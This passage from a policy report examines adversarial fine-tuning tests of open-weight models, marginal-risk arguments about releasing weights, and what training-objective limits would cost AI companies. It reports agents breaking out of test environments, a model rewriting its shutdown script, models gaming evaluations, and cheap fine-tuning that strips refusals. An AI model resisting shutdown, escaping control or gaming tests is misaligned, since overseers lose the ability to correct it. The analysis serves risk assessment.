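where p is the chance of success in one attempt and α allows for repeated attempts that fail in the same way. If p is 0.1 and the attempts are independent (α = 1), 14 attempts are enough to solve 75% of the challenges. If α is 0.5, it takes 174. For the professional challenges, the researchers estimated 367. They thought that this might be feasible for well-resourced attackers searching open-source code in private, but that it would probably deter anyone who wanted to stay unnoticed on a live system.

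The outside review was useful but narrow. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the method under a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its published account. METR could recommend only changes that OpenAI could make within 14 business days. OpenAI adopted nine of METR's 17 recommendations, including one that strengthened the attack. Earlier, o3 had beaten the experts on three of four biology tests, all except ProtocolQA, so METR asked for training data closer to ProtocolQA, and OpenAI added the protocols with inserted errors.

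METR remained concerned that OpenAI had not published its criteria for classifying a model as High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds for biology in advance, but it did not share them. Outsiders can therefore see how the tuned model compared with o3 but not how far it was below the High threshold.

OpenAI also did not ask METR to consider an actor with more resources than the imagined adversary. METR's example is a biology start-up that retrains the model heavily and publishes the result for others to build on. Under the release rule set out earlier, the relevant budget is the start-up's.

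### What the study did not test

The study did not test long-horizon autonomy. OpenAI's framework also covers self-improvement, a model's ability to speed up AI research, but Wallace and colleagues did no malicious fine-tuning for it. They judged gpt-oss-120b to be well below the threshold and expected further training to add little, because the main training had already included many software and research tasks. OpenAI tested self-improvement on the released model and on a version without refusals, using tasks such as fixing software bugs and replicating research papers. These tests did not measure whether the model could pursue a goal for days, copy itself to other machines or hide from a monitor.

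Wallace and colleagues expected little gain because OpenAI had already given gpt-oss-120b extensive reinforcement learning as an agent. This reasoning is plausible for that model, but it does not apply to a model trained under a limit on reward type or horizon, because such a limit would restrict that kind of training.

Post-training alone more than doubled the ExploitBench score of Z.AI's GLM-5.3, so the small cyber gain in OpenAI's study may not hold for larger training programmes. The two cases are not directly comparable because the models and tests differed.

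The results are also specific to models from 2025. In a master's project at Tsinghua University, *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management*, Zhang (2026) notes that by December 2025 DeepSeek had an open model that beat OpenAI's GPT-5 on many reasoning benchmarks. Closeness to o3 is therefore weak evidence about today's open models.

Other developers have been slow to follow OpenAI's example. When Casper and colleagues reviewed the field, gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight release they knew of whose developer had reported running adversarial fine-tuning tests before release. Recommendations to run such tests are now common. Besides Concordia AI and Z.AI's framework, *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of biological risks, lists performance after adversarial fine-tuning among the things to evaluate before release. There are still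 no standard procedures for these tests.

### A protocol for re-testing

A developer should first decide whom the test will imitate. Zhang argues that evaluators often leave their assumptions about the attacker vague, so others cannot tell what the results mean. Zhang proposes describing the attacker by six attributes before testing. The table applies these attributes to a fictional software company that wants a more persistent agent.

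| Attribute | Invented example |
|---|---|
| Technical sophistication | Has run reinforcement learning on large models |
| Prior domain knowledge | Expert in business software |
| Organisational capacity | 15 engineers |
| Operational infrastructure | A rented computing cluster and a set of practice environments |
| Financial capacity | $1 million |
| Time horizon | Six months of work |

Zhang's time horizon is the attacker's timescale and is unrelated to the training horizon. Zhang designed the attributes to describe people who want to make weapons or carry out cyberattacks, but they also suit an honest company, which is more likely to remove a training limit. A developer would need at least one profile for each kind of actor. Wallace and colleagues specified their adversary's skills, infrastructure and approximate budget, but not how long the adversary could work.

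Zhang compares fixing the profile in advance to the analysis plans that medical researchers register before a trial. Fixing it early stops a developer who sees a worrying result from then deciding that no real attacker would have spent so much.

The testers then spend the budget as the profiled team would. They remove refusals, replace process rewards with outcome rewards, lengthen the training horizon and build scaffolding around the resulting model. They should also train the model to imitate records of a long-horizon agent's work, which may be cheaper. Casper and colleagues point out that pruning (deleting some of the weights), merging models and storing the weights at lower precision can also weaken safeguards, and that fine-tuning's success can depend on details such as the learning rate. Since nobody can try every combination, the testers could run many cheap attempts and spend most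 of the money on the most promising.

They should also record capability at several points as they spend the budget. The hypothetical model from earlier gains 2 of its 10 hours from the last $400,000, so a team with a slightly larger budget would probably get further. If its capability had stopped rising at $300,000, the result would be less sensitive to an error in the budget.

To test a training limit against the worst case, testers must carry out the training the limit was meant to prevent. Cohen and colleagues argue that nobody can safely test a sufficiently capable long-term planner, and several of the 2026 break-ins happened during evaluations. The testers would therefore need sealed environments and a rule for stopping. If the release threshold is a task horizon of 8 hours and the safety margin is 3 hours, they can stop as soon as a tuned version exceeds 5 hours. The model has then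 failed, and more training would only produce a more dangerous agent. They have to check the model after each small amount of training, because its capability may jump between checks.

Testers should check misuse and autonomy on the same tuned versions. gpt-oss-120b failed at hacking largely because it used its time poorly and stopped too early, and training on long tasks might correct those faults. A developer who trained one version on hacking puzzles and another for persistence, and tested each only on the skill it was trained for, could miss the danger of a model that combines both.

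The margin has to allow for several kinds of error. In the example, the developer might divide the 3 hours into half an hour for measurement error, an hour for better methods that outsiders could find on the same budget, and an hour and a half for methods that nobody has invented yet. The developer could check the second allowance by giving an outside team the same budget without showing it the internal results. If the outside team reaches 6 hours and the developer's own team reached 5, the internal search missed at least an hour.

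The developer should fix the decision rule before it sees the results. METR prefers that developers publish their thresholds and keep them the same from one model to the next. As a compromise, it suggests that developers update the thresholds regularly but share the new values with the public or outside reviewers before any evaluation that uses them. If a model fails, the developer can still host it on its own servers, with the restrictions on training described earlier.

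### Three moments for testing

Developers need different tests before publishing weights, before opening a fine-tuning service and before serving a model that a customer has tuned.

| Moment | What to test | Budget to assume | What the developer can still do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before publishing weights | Versions modified by every affordable method | That of the best-funded group likely to share its work | Nothing about copies already downloaded |
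| Before opening a fine-tuning service | Versions trained through the service, including by attempts to evade its rules | What a customer could buy under the service's limits | Change the rules or close the service |
| Before serving a tuned model | That model's abilities and behaviour | None, because the customer has finished training | Refuse to serve it, retrain it or withdraw it later |

Only the test before publication can prevent harm from open weights. The other tests help only with models that stay on the developer's servers. If the weights are already public, testing a fine-tuning service for the same model achieves little, because a customer the service turns away can fine-tune the model elsewhere.

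Casper and colleagues treat a fine-tuning service as a possible step toward open release. They expect developers to leave the training data unrestricted at that stage in order to watch for the misuse that would follow publication. This makes sense for learning about misuse, but under a training-objective limit it would let customers build the agents the developer had decided not to build. Vetted teams in sealed environments could provide much of the same information.

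Tests of each tuned model have to be cheap because there are so many models. Suppose a service produces 10,000 tuned models a month, of which 10 are dangerous, and an automatic test detects 90% of the dangerous ones. The service will still release about one dangerous model a month to users. The provider can't spend $1 million testing each model, so it has to find the remaining one by monitoring how it is used. The provider can't do this if the model runs on somebody else's computer.

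### When to test again

A test result goes out of date when the model changes. Concordia AI and Z.AI recommend that developers re-test the affected parts after any material change in training data, post-training methods, model architecture, tools and agent abilities, or release mode. For instance, a developer that gives its hosted model access to a terminal would repeat its hacking and autonomy tests but might not need to repeat those on laboratory protocols.

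For a model trained under a limit, a change of training objective should also count as material, however small the run. A developer might start to reward final results, double the number of steps over which a reward can flow back, or let a fine-tuning service accept graders that customers have trained. Each change could alter the capability the model can reach, or its behaviour, with little extra computation.

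*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (METR, 2025) compares twelve companies' policies. Nine address when or how often to evaluate models, typically before deployment, during training and after deployment, but only seven address how to elicit a model's full capability.

Some policies have set numerical triggers. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, one of those METR compared, called for a comprehensive assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) or after six months' worth of fine-tuning and other improvements. Anthropic replaced that version in February 2026 with one built around safety roadmaps and risk reports, so these figures are an example of such a trigger but not a guide to the company's current commitments.

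A compute trigger alone would miss a small run that introduces outcome rewards for the first time. Concordia AI and Z.AI's list of material changes includes only things the developer does, but reachable capability can also rise when someone else publishes a better training method. A developer should therefore also re-test after a fixed period, and sooner if a cheap new method appears.

These triggers are more useful for hosted models than for published weights, because a developer can tighten access to a hosted model after a bad result. If modifications halve in cost every year, as in the earlier illustration, a developer that re-tests a hosted model every six months therefore has to allow for an outsider's budget going only about 1.4 times as far. For published weights, the margin has to cover the whole period in which people are likely to use them. Re-testing a published model can still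 warn defenders and improve the next release decision, but it cannot reverse the release.

### Limits of worst-case testing

Testers may not be good enough at attacking the model. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small, that they used simple scaffolding, and that they did not try restoring the biological texts OpenAI had filtered out of pretraining. They found that gpt-oss-120b performed about as well on biology as o4-mini, an OpenAI model trained without that filtering, which suggests that restoring the texts might gain little.

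A company that wants to publish a model benefits from testing it with a weak attack, because a weak attack that fails looks much like a strong one that fails. Casper and colleagues warn that without common tests, developers have an incentive to pass evaluations with superficial safeguards. The best remedy is an independent team with its own budget, provided it has more than 14 business days and can criticise the threshold as well as the method.

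Models may also behave differently when tested. Concordia AI and Z.AI note that frontier models increasingly distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. Fine-tuning partly prevents a model from hiding its ability, because the training rewards success, but this may not extend to tasks unlike those in training. The problem is more serious for tuned models on a hosted service, because the provider also tests their behaviour, and a model that recognises the test may behave well only until customers start using it.

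Errors can also make a model look more capable than it is. METR reports that an earlier version of ProtocolQA overestimated performance, and OpenAI had to fix it and rerun all the models. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* gives another cause: a model may already have seen material resembling the test questions in pretraining. A developer who ignores these errors could withhold a useful model unnecessarily.

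Cost limits how much of this testing is possible. Casper and colleagues describe exhaustive testing of attacks as computationally prohibitive. A large developer can afford a few serious attempts to attack its model at each major release, but a small one may not be able to afford any. Platforms that host thousands of modified models cannot test each one this way.

Even a large developer may not get a clear answer from testing. Zhang cites the computer scientist David Krueger, who told Canada's House of Commons in February 2026 that existing tests can show that a system is dangerous but not that it is safe. The same month, according to Zhang, Anthropic said that even after extensive evaluations it could not confidently rule out that Claude Opus 4.6 would help moderately resourced state programmes to develop weapons of mass destruction. Anthropic keeps that model on its own servers, so it can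 respond by monitoring use and tightening access. A developer that publishes weights can do neither afterwards, so under a rule that requires a safety margin it should treat an inconclusive test as a failed one.

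## What does the marginal-risk test say about such a regime?

The release rules discussed so far compare a model with a fixed threshold, such as a task horizon of 8 hours. Many researchers and officials would rather judge a release by its marginal risk, which is the risk it adds to what existing models and tools already make possible. If anyone can download an equally capable agent today, withholding one more protects almost nobody, and the public loses the model's benefits. Under this test, the case for withholding a model trained under a training-objective limit depends heavily on what other companies have published.

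### The framework of Kapoor and colleagues

Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, gave the test its usual form. The 25 authors worked at universities, non-profit groups and companies such as Meta and Hugging Face. They argued that people disagreed about the dangers of open models partly because each study examined a different part of the problem. They adapted threat modelling, a method from computer security, into six steps for any one kind of misuse:

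1. Name the threat, including who would carry it out, how, and with what resources.
2. Establish how large the risk is without open models.
3. Establish which defences already exist.
4. Look for evidence that open models raise the risk, given those defences.
5. Estimate how easily defenders could respond to the increase, perhaps by using open models themselves.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties.

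In phishing, for example, scammers already write deceptive emails by hand, and mail filters catch many of these emails whether a person or a model wrote them. An open model therefore adds risk only if its emails get past the filters more often, or arrive in numbers that the filters can't handle.

Kapoor and colleagues judged the marginal risk of open models considerable for fake sexual images of real people and low for automated searches for software flaws. People could already fake such images with Photoshop, and a bot on the messaging service Telegram had used older techniques to make over 100,000 of them, all of women. But anyone can fine-tune an open image model on a particular person, non-experts can then use the result, and some of these models run on a phone. Kapoor and colleagues also saw no easy defence. In the case of software flaws, attackers already had free search tools, defenders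 could use the same ones, and Kapoor and colleagues knew of no malicious user who had succeeded in automating the search with an open model.

The verdict on software flaws rested on three stated assumptions: that defenders would keep better access to the best tools, that they would invest in using them, and that stronger models would not dramatically shift the balance between attack and defence. The assumptions about access and balance look weaker now. GLM-5.3 has succeeded at multi-step attacks in outside tests, and Zhang cites early polling in which experts lean towards thinking that AI favours attackers, at least in the short term. The 2024 verdict is therefore a poor guide to a model released in 2026, though anyone can rerun the six steps with new evidence.

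Kapoor and colleagues also examined seven earlier studies of misuse and found that six had left steps incomplete. These gaps did not make the studies wrong, but they meant that the studies could not show a marginal risk on their own. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledged that their own framework has no way to weigh the added benefits of a release against the added risks, and that it can't account for dangers nobody has thought of. They therefore did not offer it as a complete basis for deciding whether to publish.

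### The American government's version

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 called for advice on open weights, and the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration responded with *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). The report counts a risk as marginal only if it is greater with public weights than with closed ones, greater than the risk from other technology such as search engines, and greater than the risk from weights already in circulation. The last condition matters most to any rule that restricts release, because officials have to show that future models will be substantially more dangerous than those people have already downloaded.

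NTIA concluded that the evidence at the time did not justify restrictions but did not rule out a future need for them. It advised the government to collect evidence, compare it with thresholds set for each risk, and act, possibly by restricting weights, when the added risks substantially outweighed the added benefits. The advice against restriction covered "currently available systems" (NTIA fact sheet, 2024).

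An appendix gives an example of a threshold for weapons. Officials would track how much education a person needs to make a weapon with a model's help, and how hard the materials are to buy. If someone with a specialised master's degree could do it with materials that a specialist supplier sells without legal restriction, the government would consider restricting either the weights or the materials. If the supplier were heavily regulated, the government would do nothing. A similar scheme for training-objective limits could track the cost of adding outcome rewards to a released model and the hardware needed to run the result.

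NTIA gave two warnings about the marginal-risk test. The first is that the existence of unsafe open models does not make it wise to distribute another equally unsafe one. The second is that researchers mostly study models after release, so the evidence that would justify restricting a model may appear only when it is too late to do so.

### A limited model beside an unlimited rival

For a model trained under a limit, the threat is an outsider who adds outcome rewards over a long horizon and deploys the resulting agent. The six steps fit this case imperfectly, because Kapoor and colleagues designed them for deliberate misuse, and an honest software company is most likely to remove the limit. Open agents trained on long tasks already exist. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), in *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, judge that the open models GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 can do many of the coding and agentic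 tasks behind Anthropic's growth in revenue. They say that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, for economically valuable work. Somebody who wants a persistent open agent today would start from one of the newer models instead of paying to retrain a limited one. On present evidence, publishing a limited model adds little risk.

The invented example from the threshold discussion shows how much this verdict depends on the baseline, the set of existing models used for comparison. If E is the set of open models that people can already download, the capability that a release adds for a team with budget B is

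ΔC(M, B) = max { 0, C*(M, B) − max C*(N, B) }, where N ranges over E

The limited model has a task horizon of 2 hours as released and 10 hours after $1 million of further training. If the best existing open model is the invented one whose developer had already trained it on outcome rewards, the same money takes that model from 2 hours to 3, so publishing the limited model adds 7 hours to the task horizon that $1 million can reach. If a rival company then publishes a model trained under no limit, with a task horizon of 9 hours that $1 million raises to 11, publishing the limited model no longer adds anything. Even people with no training budget get 9 hours from the rival's model and only 2 from the limited one.

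| Baseline for the limited model's 10 hours | Task horizon at the baseline | What publishing adds |
|---|---|---|
| Best open model before the rival's release | 3 hours | 7 hours |
| Rival's model as released | 9 hours | 1 hour |
| Rival's model after the same further training | 11 hours | Nothing |
| Limited model on its developer's servers, with capped fine-tuning (assumed) | 3 hours | 7 hours |

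The test has to compare the horizons outsiders could reach with each model. Setting the limited model's reachable 10 hours against the rival's 9 hours as released exaggerates the added risk. Comparing both models as released understates it, and would approve the limited model even if the rival's had a horizon of only 3 hours and could go no further, although outsiders could then take the limited model to 10. Comparing the limited model with its hosted version isolates the effect of handing over the weights but ignores what rivals have published, so NTIA counts a risk as marginal only if it also exceeds the risk from existing open weights.

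The fixed 8-hour threshold still rules out publication, because 10 hours exceeds it. That threshold measures whether the model could become dangerous, but the marginal-risk test measures whether withholding it would help, and after the rival's release it would not help much. A developer that is the only one to adopt a training limit therefore has little reason, on marginal risk, to withhold its weights. If most open developers adopted the same limit, the rival's 9-hour model would not exist, and each of them would have a strong reason to withhold.

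Publishing a limited model might even reduce risk if people used it instead of the rival's. The framework of Kapoor and colleagues does not include this benefit. The benefit would probably be small in this example, since few businesses would switch from a 9-hour agent to a 2-hour one, and some of those that did would add the missing training.

### What withholding costs defenders and researchers

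The marginal-risk test guards against giving up the benefits of open weights without gaining any safety. Some of those benefits are themselves protective. Concordia AI and Z.AI point out that defenders can adapt an open model and run it on their own machines to look for flaws or respond to an attack, without depending on a few closed providers. NTIA adds that they can do this without sending sensitive data to another company. A hospital responding to a network intrusion, for example, may not want to upload its records.

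Researchers also need weights for some kinds of work. Studies of how a model computes its answers require access to its internal numbers, and others can't repeat experiments on a closed model once the company retires it. Rosati and colleagues could cast doubt on the durability of data filtering because they had the filtered models' weights and could change them. An outside test of whether a training limit survives modest fine-tuning would need similar access. NTIA argued more generally that banning releases would also cut off the evidence needed to decide whether a ban was right.

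Some of this does not require publishing the weights. Developers can give vetted researchers the weights or let them run experiments on the developers' servers, although the developers then choose who checks their claims. They can also give some security teams early access, but they are unlikely to select a small hospital or a university in a poor country. Gomes cites a count by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins that found public cloud regions in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the processors that AI needs. He argues that for much of the world, open weights are among the few practical ways to adapt a strong model locally.

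Gomes also argues that the real weakness is fine-tuning, which restricting weights doesn't address. In research he cites, Qi and colleagues used OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service to undo GPT-3.5 Turbo's safety training with ten hostile examples, for less than $0.20. Their attacks also worked on Llama-2, an open model. If customers can remove a closed model's safeguards this way, keeping its weights secret solves only part of the problem.

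This is a good argument against a regime that covers only weights, but a weaker one against restricting weights at all. Fine-tuning on ten examples is enough to remove refusals, but building a long-horizon agent takes far more training. A provider can restrict that training on its own servers, but not on downloaded weights. Gomes's evidence therefore supports rules on fine-tuning services alongside rules on release. His broader warning, that restriction pushes people towards less visible suppliers, is strongest when an equally good open rival exists, which is also when the marginal-risk test favours publication.

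### Who sets the baseline

The warning that small increases in risk add up over successive releases, which Concordia AI and Z.AI repeat in their framework, comes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Suppose companies treat a release as harmless if it raises the reachable task horizon of the best open model by no more than 15%. Starting from 3 hours, seven such releases bring it to just under 8 hours and an eighth to 9.2:

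3 × 1.15⁸ ≈ 9.2

Every company kept to the rule, and together they passed the 8-hour threshold.

The baseline drifts because the rule tolerates small additions. Allowing only releases that add nothing would in principle keep companies that obeyed the rule from moving the baseline, but testers measure only a lower bound on reachable capability, so a model that seems to add nothing may add a little, and those errors can accumulate in the same way. Measuring every release against the baseline on a fixed date would stop the drift, but all developers would then share one total allowance of, say, 3 hours, and the first to publish could use it up.

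Comparing new models with existing ones also lets companies influence the baseline for their own test. GLM-5.3 is the strongest open model on Epoch AI's index of cyber ability, so Z.AI's next release would be compared mainly with its last one. A rule could bar developers from citing their own earlier models, but two companies could still take turns citing each other's. DeepSeek's tiers have the same weakness because they depend on the strongest open and closed models.

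The incentive is worse for a company that ignores the test. In the invented example, $1 million of further training takes the rival's model to 11 hours, while the best earlier open model reached only 3 for the same money. The rival's release therefore added 8 hours and would have failed the test. Once the rival published it anyway, the limited model passed, as would any other model that reached 11 hours or less for the same money. While a careful developer spends six months on re-testing, a less careful one may release a model that determines the result.

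The comparison also needs a shared baseline, which Zhang, drawing on the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, notes is often hard to establish. Two companies can reach opposite conclusions about the same model by choosing different rivals, budgets or tests. A developer that relies on marginal risk to release a model above its threshold should therefore have to name the rival model, further train both models with the same budget, and publish the comparison. The threshold itself should stay the same, because the 9-hour model may be a reason to release one particular model but not to regard 9 hours as safe.

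### Does open release make loss of control worse?

The leading applications of the marginal-risk test to open models leave out loss of control, the danger that limits on training objectives address. Kapoor and colleagues exclude "speculative AI takeover scenarios" in a footnote. NTIA called evasion of human control an "as-yet speculative" risk because agents of the time could not do complex or open-ended tasks independently, and said that it could not yet discuss the subject in depth. Concordia AI and Z.AI, as described earlier, leave out loss of control for lack of substantial evidence that open release makes it worse. NTIA's reason is weaker now, since agents broke out of test environments several times in 2026. None of these documents assessed the marginal risk of losing control, so none of them shows that it is low.

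The position of Concordia AI and Z.AI has some support. The best-documented break-outs of 2026 involved closed models at OpenAI and Anthropic, and the companies' control over their own servers did not prevent them. The largest open models need substantial computing power, and NTIA observes that large or heavily used models tend to run in commercial data centres, where legal measures such as takedown requests are more likely to work. Nobody can recall released weights, but a data centre can switch off a copy running on its machines. Companies with stronger closed models should also encounter dangerous behaviour first and have time to warn others, provided they recognise and report it.

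The opposing argument is that nobody can recall or shut down every copy of an open model. After the 2026 incidents, OpenAI and Anthropic stopped some of their training. If a thousand groups had been running the same agent, no single decision could have stopped it. The French company Mistral published one of its models through BitTorrent, a file-sharing system that no single party controls. Open models also reach people who take fewer precautions, and NTIA itself noted that users can remove safeguards and give a model more permissions than its developer intended.

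The number of operators matters even if nearly all of them are careful. If each of n operators has an independent chance p of losing control of an agent in a year, the chance that at least one does is

P = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With 10,000 operators and a chance of 1 in 100,000 each, P is about 9.5%. If the agent ran only on a provider's servers, and the provider caught nine in ten of these cases in time, P would be about 1%. These figures are invented, but much of the dispute is about how much a provider would really reduce P. A provider that caught hardly any cases would offer little advantage over open release. If a rival's equally capable agent is already public, the 10,000 operators can use that one instead, so this argument too is strongest for a limit that many developers share.

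Concordia AI and Z.AI would strengthen their position with evidence that provider control makes little difference. Researchers could give the same agent tasks on a monitored service and on ordinary users' machines, then compare how often it exceeded its instructions and how long the operator took to stop it. They would also have to test versions that downstream developers had fine-tuned, since many users run those. Similar results in both settings would suggest that open release adds little risk.

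Those who fear open release need to show that open models, after affordable training, can copy themselves, hide from monitors and obtain computing power outside a laboratory, and that their operators fail to stop them more often than providers fail to stop closed models. For a limit on training objectives, they also need to show that the limit makes a model less likely to resist control and that outsiders' training reverses this effect. The clearest evidence would be a case in which someone lost control of an open agent and could not shut it down, but waiting for one could allow serious harm.

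Some evidence for this side already exists. In the Concordia AI test described earlier, a DeepSeek model tried to rewrite its shutdown script more than three times as often without the provider's filters, which people who download the weights do not get. This is thin evidence, since it comes from one model in one artificial test and users could add their own filters, but the test did measure a difference between hosted and downloaded use. The framework's list of accidents also includes harmless fine-tuning that erodes a model's safety training, and flaws in a base model that spread to the products built on it. If fine-tuning eroded the training that makes a model accept shutdown, the accident could become a loss of control.

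The lack of reported cases is also weaker evidence of safety for open models than for closed ones, because a private user has no security team and no duty to report. Suppose ten agents of each kind escape their operators' control in a year, and the public learns of nine of the closed cases and two of the open ones. Open models would look more than four times as safe when they were equally dangerous. Concordia AI and Z.AI acknowledge that decentralised release makes it harder to track how people use a model and what effects it has. Their commitment to add loss of control when evidence appears makes sense only if someone can collect that evidence.

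### How long withholding works

Withholding a model's weights limits access only until somebody else publishes an equivalent model. NTIA called the delay between a capability's first appearance in closed models and in open ones the "policymaking runway", and advised the government to measure it. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, 2025) put the delay at less than a year in November 2025. More recent estimates are shorter.

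| Measure | Delay of open models behind closed ones | Date |
|---|---|---|
| General capability, Epoch AI | 3 months | October 2025 |
| General capability, Epoch AI | 4 months on average since January | May 2026 |
| Spatial reasoning about furniture assembly, Epoch AI | About 7 months | September 2026 |
| Cyber ability, Epoch AI | 6 to 7 months | October 2026 |

The general figures come from Epoch AI, whose Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into one score. In May, open-weight models trailed closed models by an average of 8 points on that index, about the difference between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) described the gap as slightly wider than in October 2025, but an increase of one month is small for a measure that depends on when a few models are released. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives the newer figure for cyber ability, which puts GLM-5.3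 level with the best closed models of 6 to 7 months earlier.

None of these figures measures the ability to work towards a distant goal or to escape control. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI, reports a gap of roughly 3 to 7 months on Epoch AI's index since R1. It considers both that index and one from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation incomplete. Both measures test coding by running models in a simple loop with a fixed budget of text, although developers train their models inside more elaborate harnesses. The gap in long-running work could be wider or narrower than either measure suggests.

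Based on these figures, withholding the weights of a frontier closed model would delay public access to similar abilities by roughly four to seven months. The delay is useful if people use it well. In July 2026, the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI) described the gap as preparation time, in which defenders with access to the best closed models can act before the same cyber abilities become available without safeguards. Several months is enough for a software company to find and repair many flaws, and perhaps for a government to decide on an emergency measure, but it is short for passing a law and very short for negotiating a treaty.

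The restrictions delay outsiders less when the developer's model is behind the frontier. Suppose that the task horizon of the best open model doubles every six months. If it is 3 hours today, it will reach the 10 hours that the limited model could achieve in a little over ten months, because 6 × log₂(10/3) ≈ 10.4. If the rival has already published its 9-hour model, open models will reach 10 hours in less than one month. The developer has to estimate this period from rivals' likely releases, and should base the estimate on when outsiders could train a rival's model to 10 hours, which may be well before anyone publishes a model that already has a 10-hour horizon.

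The delay also depends on developers' choices. It ends when the first open developer publishes its weights, however many others hold back. Agreement among the few developers able to publish near-frontier weights could lengthen it considerably. If only the closed companies limited their training objectives, the gap in long-horizon ability might close because the leaders had slowed down. Open developers that kept using outcome rewards could then overtake them, and withholding the limited models' weights would cause no delay.

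## What would the regime cost the companies?

A company that adopted a training-objective limit, along with release rules to protect it, could lose money in three ways. Its agents might be less capable than its rivals' because it had given up outcome rewards on long tasks. Fewer people would build on its models if it withheld the weights. Some customers would leave if it restricted what they could train through its fine-tuning service. These losses would fall on different firms, which largely explains their public positions on open weights. Nearly all the figures come from the companies or the press, and the most detailed are in Anthropic's IPO prospectus, filed in October 2026.

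### Weaker agents

Programming agents are the clearest case of a product that earns money by finishing long jobs. According to press figures in DonanımHaber's *Anthropic, 2028’de 70 milyar dolar gelir hedefliyor* (November 2025), annual revenue from Anthropic's agent Claude Code had quickly risen from $400 million to $1 billion. PitchBook (2026), which sells analysis to investors, later put it at $2.5 billion, with 54% of the enterprise coding market. Anthropic's total revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, up from $1.16 billion a year earlier, according to the prospectus figures in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues, existential risks* (2026).

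These sums are the revenue exposed to a cap, and the loss would be smaller. A cap that allowed outcome rewards for short, checkable jobs would hardly affect a customer whose agent repairs a program in ten steps. It would hurt jobs that run for hours or days, but the reported revenue does not separate those from short ones. There is also no good measure of how much worse a capped agent would be at long jobs. Farquhar and colleagues' language-model experiments had only two steps each. Z.AI's extra post-training made GLM-5.3 much better at command-line work, but it is unclear how much of that gain a cap would have ruled out.

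Companies could gain from the regime on some tasks. The MONA agent wrote better programs than the ordinary agent, and customers who pay for working software would prefer that agent. The cost is highest on tasks where outcomes are easy to check but a brilliant step looks pointless to a reviewer.

Customers would quickly notice a weaker agent. Yeni Şafak's *Anthropic IPO faces commoditization risks* reports that more than 80% of Anthropic's revenue in the last quarter before its IPO filing came from models less than six months old. Dagens PS's *Anthropics prospekt innehåller både risker och krav på nya modeller* reports that two customers supplied nearly a quarter of its 2025 revenue and that many of its largest customers have no long contracts. A company in that position could lose a good part of its income within a year of falling behind.

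Anthropic would also lose a tool it uses itself. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi reads the prospectus as a plan built on recursive self-improvement, in which models do more and more of the work of building their successors. Anthropic claims in the prospectus that it will lose to its rivals without this. An agent that can run a research project for weeks is close to what Cohen and colleagues want to forbid, so a strict limit would interfere with the company's main plan as well as its current sales.

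### Lost adoption

Open models reach many users but earn much less money than closed ones. Yeni Şafak reports that on the software platform Vercel, the share of text handled by open models rose from 13% in April 2026 to over half in August, yet Anthropic took nearly two-thirds of the spending. The rest was split among all open models and Anthropic's closed competitors. Vercel is only one platform, and its customers may not be typical. But Yeni Şafak also reports that the Chinese company Moonshot sells Kimi K3.1 Pro at half the price of Claude Opus 5.5, which is consistent with open models earning less.

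A firm that already keeps its weights private would lose almost nothing under a rule on releasing them. It might gain, because the rule would limit open models, which push its prices down. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, after a fivefold cut by OpenAI in July. According to the research firm Morningstar, the price of AI text processing fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents. Competition among the closed companies explains some of that fall, so it doesn't measure how much open models cost them.

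A firm that competes through openness has much more to lose, though the loss is hard to estimate because downloads bring in no money by themselves. GLM-5.3's 410,000 downloads in a month help Z.AI only if some of those users later pay for its hosted service or large hosting firms pay for a licence. Stanford HAI's *Beyond DeepSeek* (2025), a study of Chinese open-weight developers, found several strategies for turning adoption into business and judged their long-term viability uncertain. It also found that government support had played a substantial role and might not continue. If such a developer withheld its weights, it would lose the customers who chose its model because they could run it themselves, and would be selling a hosted model against stronger American ones.

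Customers sometimes have good reasons to want a model they can modify. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, Hugging Face used open models to investigate because the safeguards on Claude Opus and Fable wrongly flagged its analysis as an attack and blocked it. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* cites this as an example of the benefits of such models.

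Some companies reduce the cost by opening only part of what they make. In 2026 Meta kept its Muse Spark model closed and published the weights of another, Muse Glimmer. Meta can therefore charge for one model and attract developers with the other, and a release threshold would do it little harm if the open model stayed below it. The French company Mistral released a hosted preview of its Large 4 model before the weights. Staged release is the least costly release rule for an open developer because it only delays adoption, provided the weights eventually come out. Under a rule based on reachable capability they might not, and Mistral would then bear the full cost of withholding them. Neither company was protecting a training limit, so these cases show only that both can accept partial openness.

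### Lost fine-tuning customers

Fine-tuning is probably the smallest of the three costs for the large closed companies, though no one outside them can be sure. According to press figures from November 2025, OpenAI expected $1.8 billion that year from selling access to its models through its programming interface, out of total revenue of $13 billion. If that $1.8 billion includes fine-tuning, then fine-tuning would account for at most 14% of revenue, and almost certainly far less, since most of these customers only send prompts.

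The customers lost would be those that want to reward models for long-term outcomes. Under the milder rules described earlier, which permit outcome rewards on short tasks, a hospital could still train a model to assign billing codes, but a firm could not reward an agent for contracts signed three months later. The firm would have to accept a reviewer's judgement as the reward or take its records to an open model. If it chose the open model, the provider would lose the training fee and the customer's later use of the tuned model.

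Smaller companies that specialise in training other people's models would suffer much more. Services such as Tinker let customers write their own training programs, and a rule that limited which rewards customers could choose would take away most of what these services sell. Exempting them would lead the large companies' customers to switch to them.

| Business | Cost of capping its own agents | Cost of withholding weights | Cost of restricting fine-tuning |
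|---|---|---|---|
| Sells hosted access to closed models | High, because customers switch easily | Almost none, with a gain if open rivals must also withhold | Probably low |
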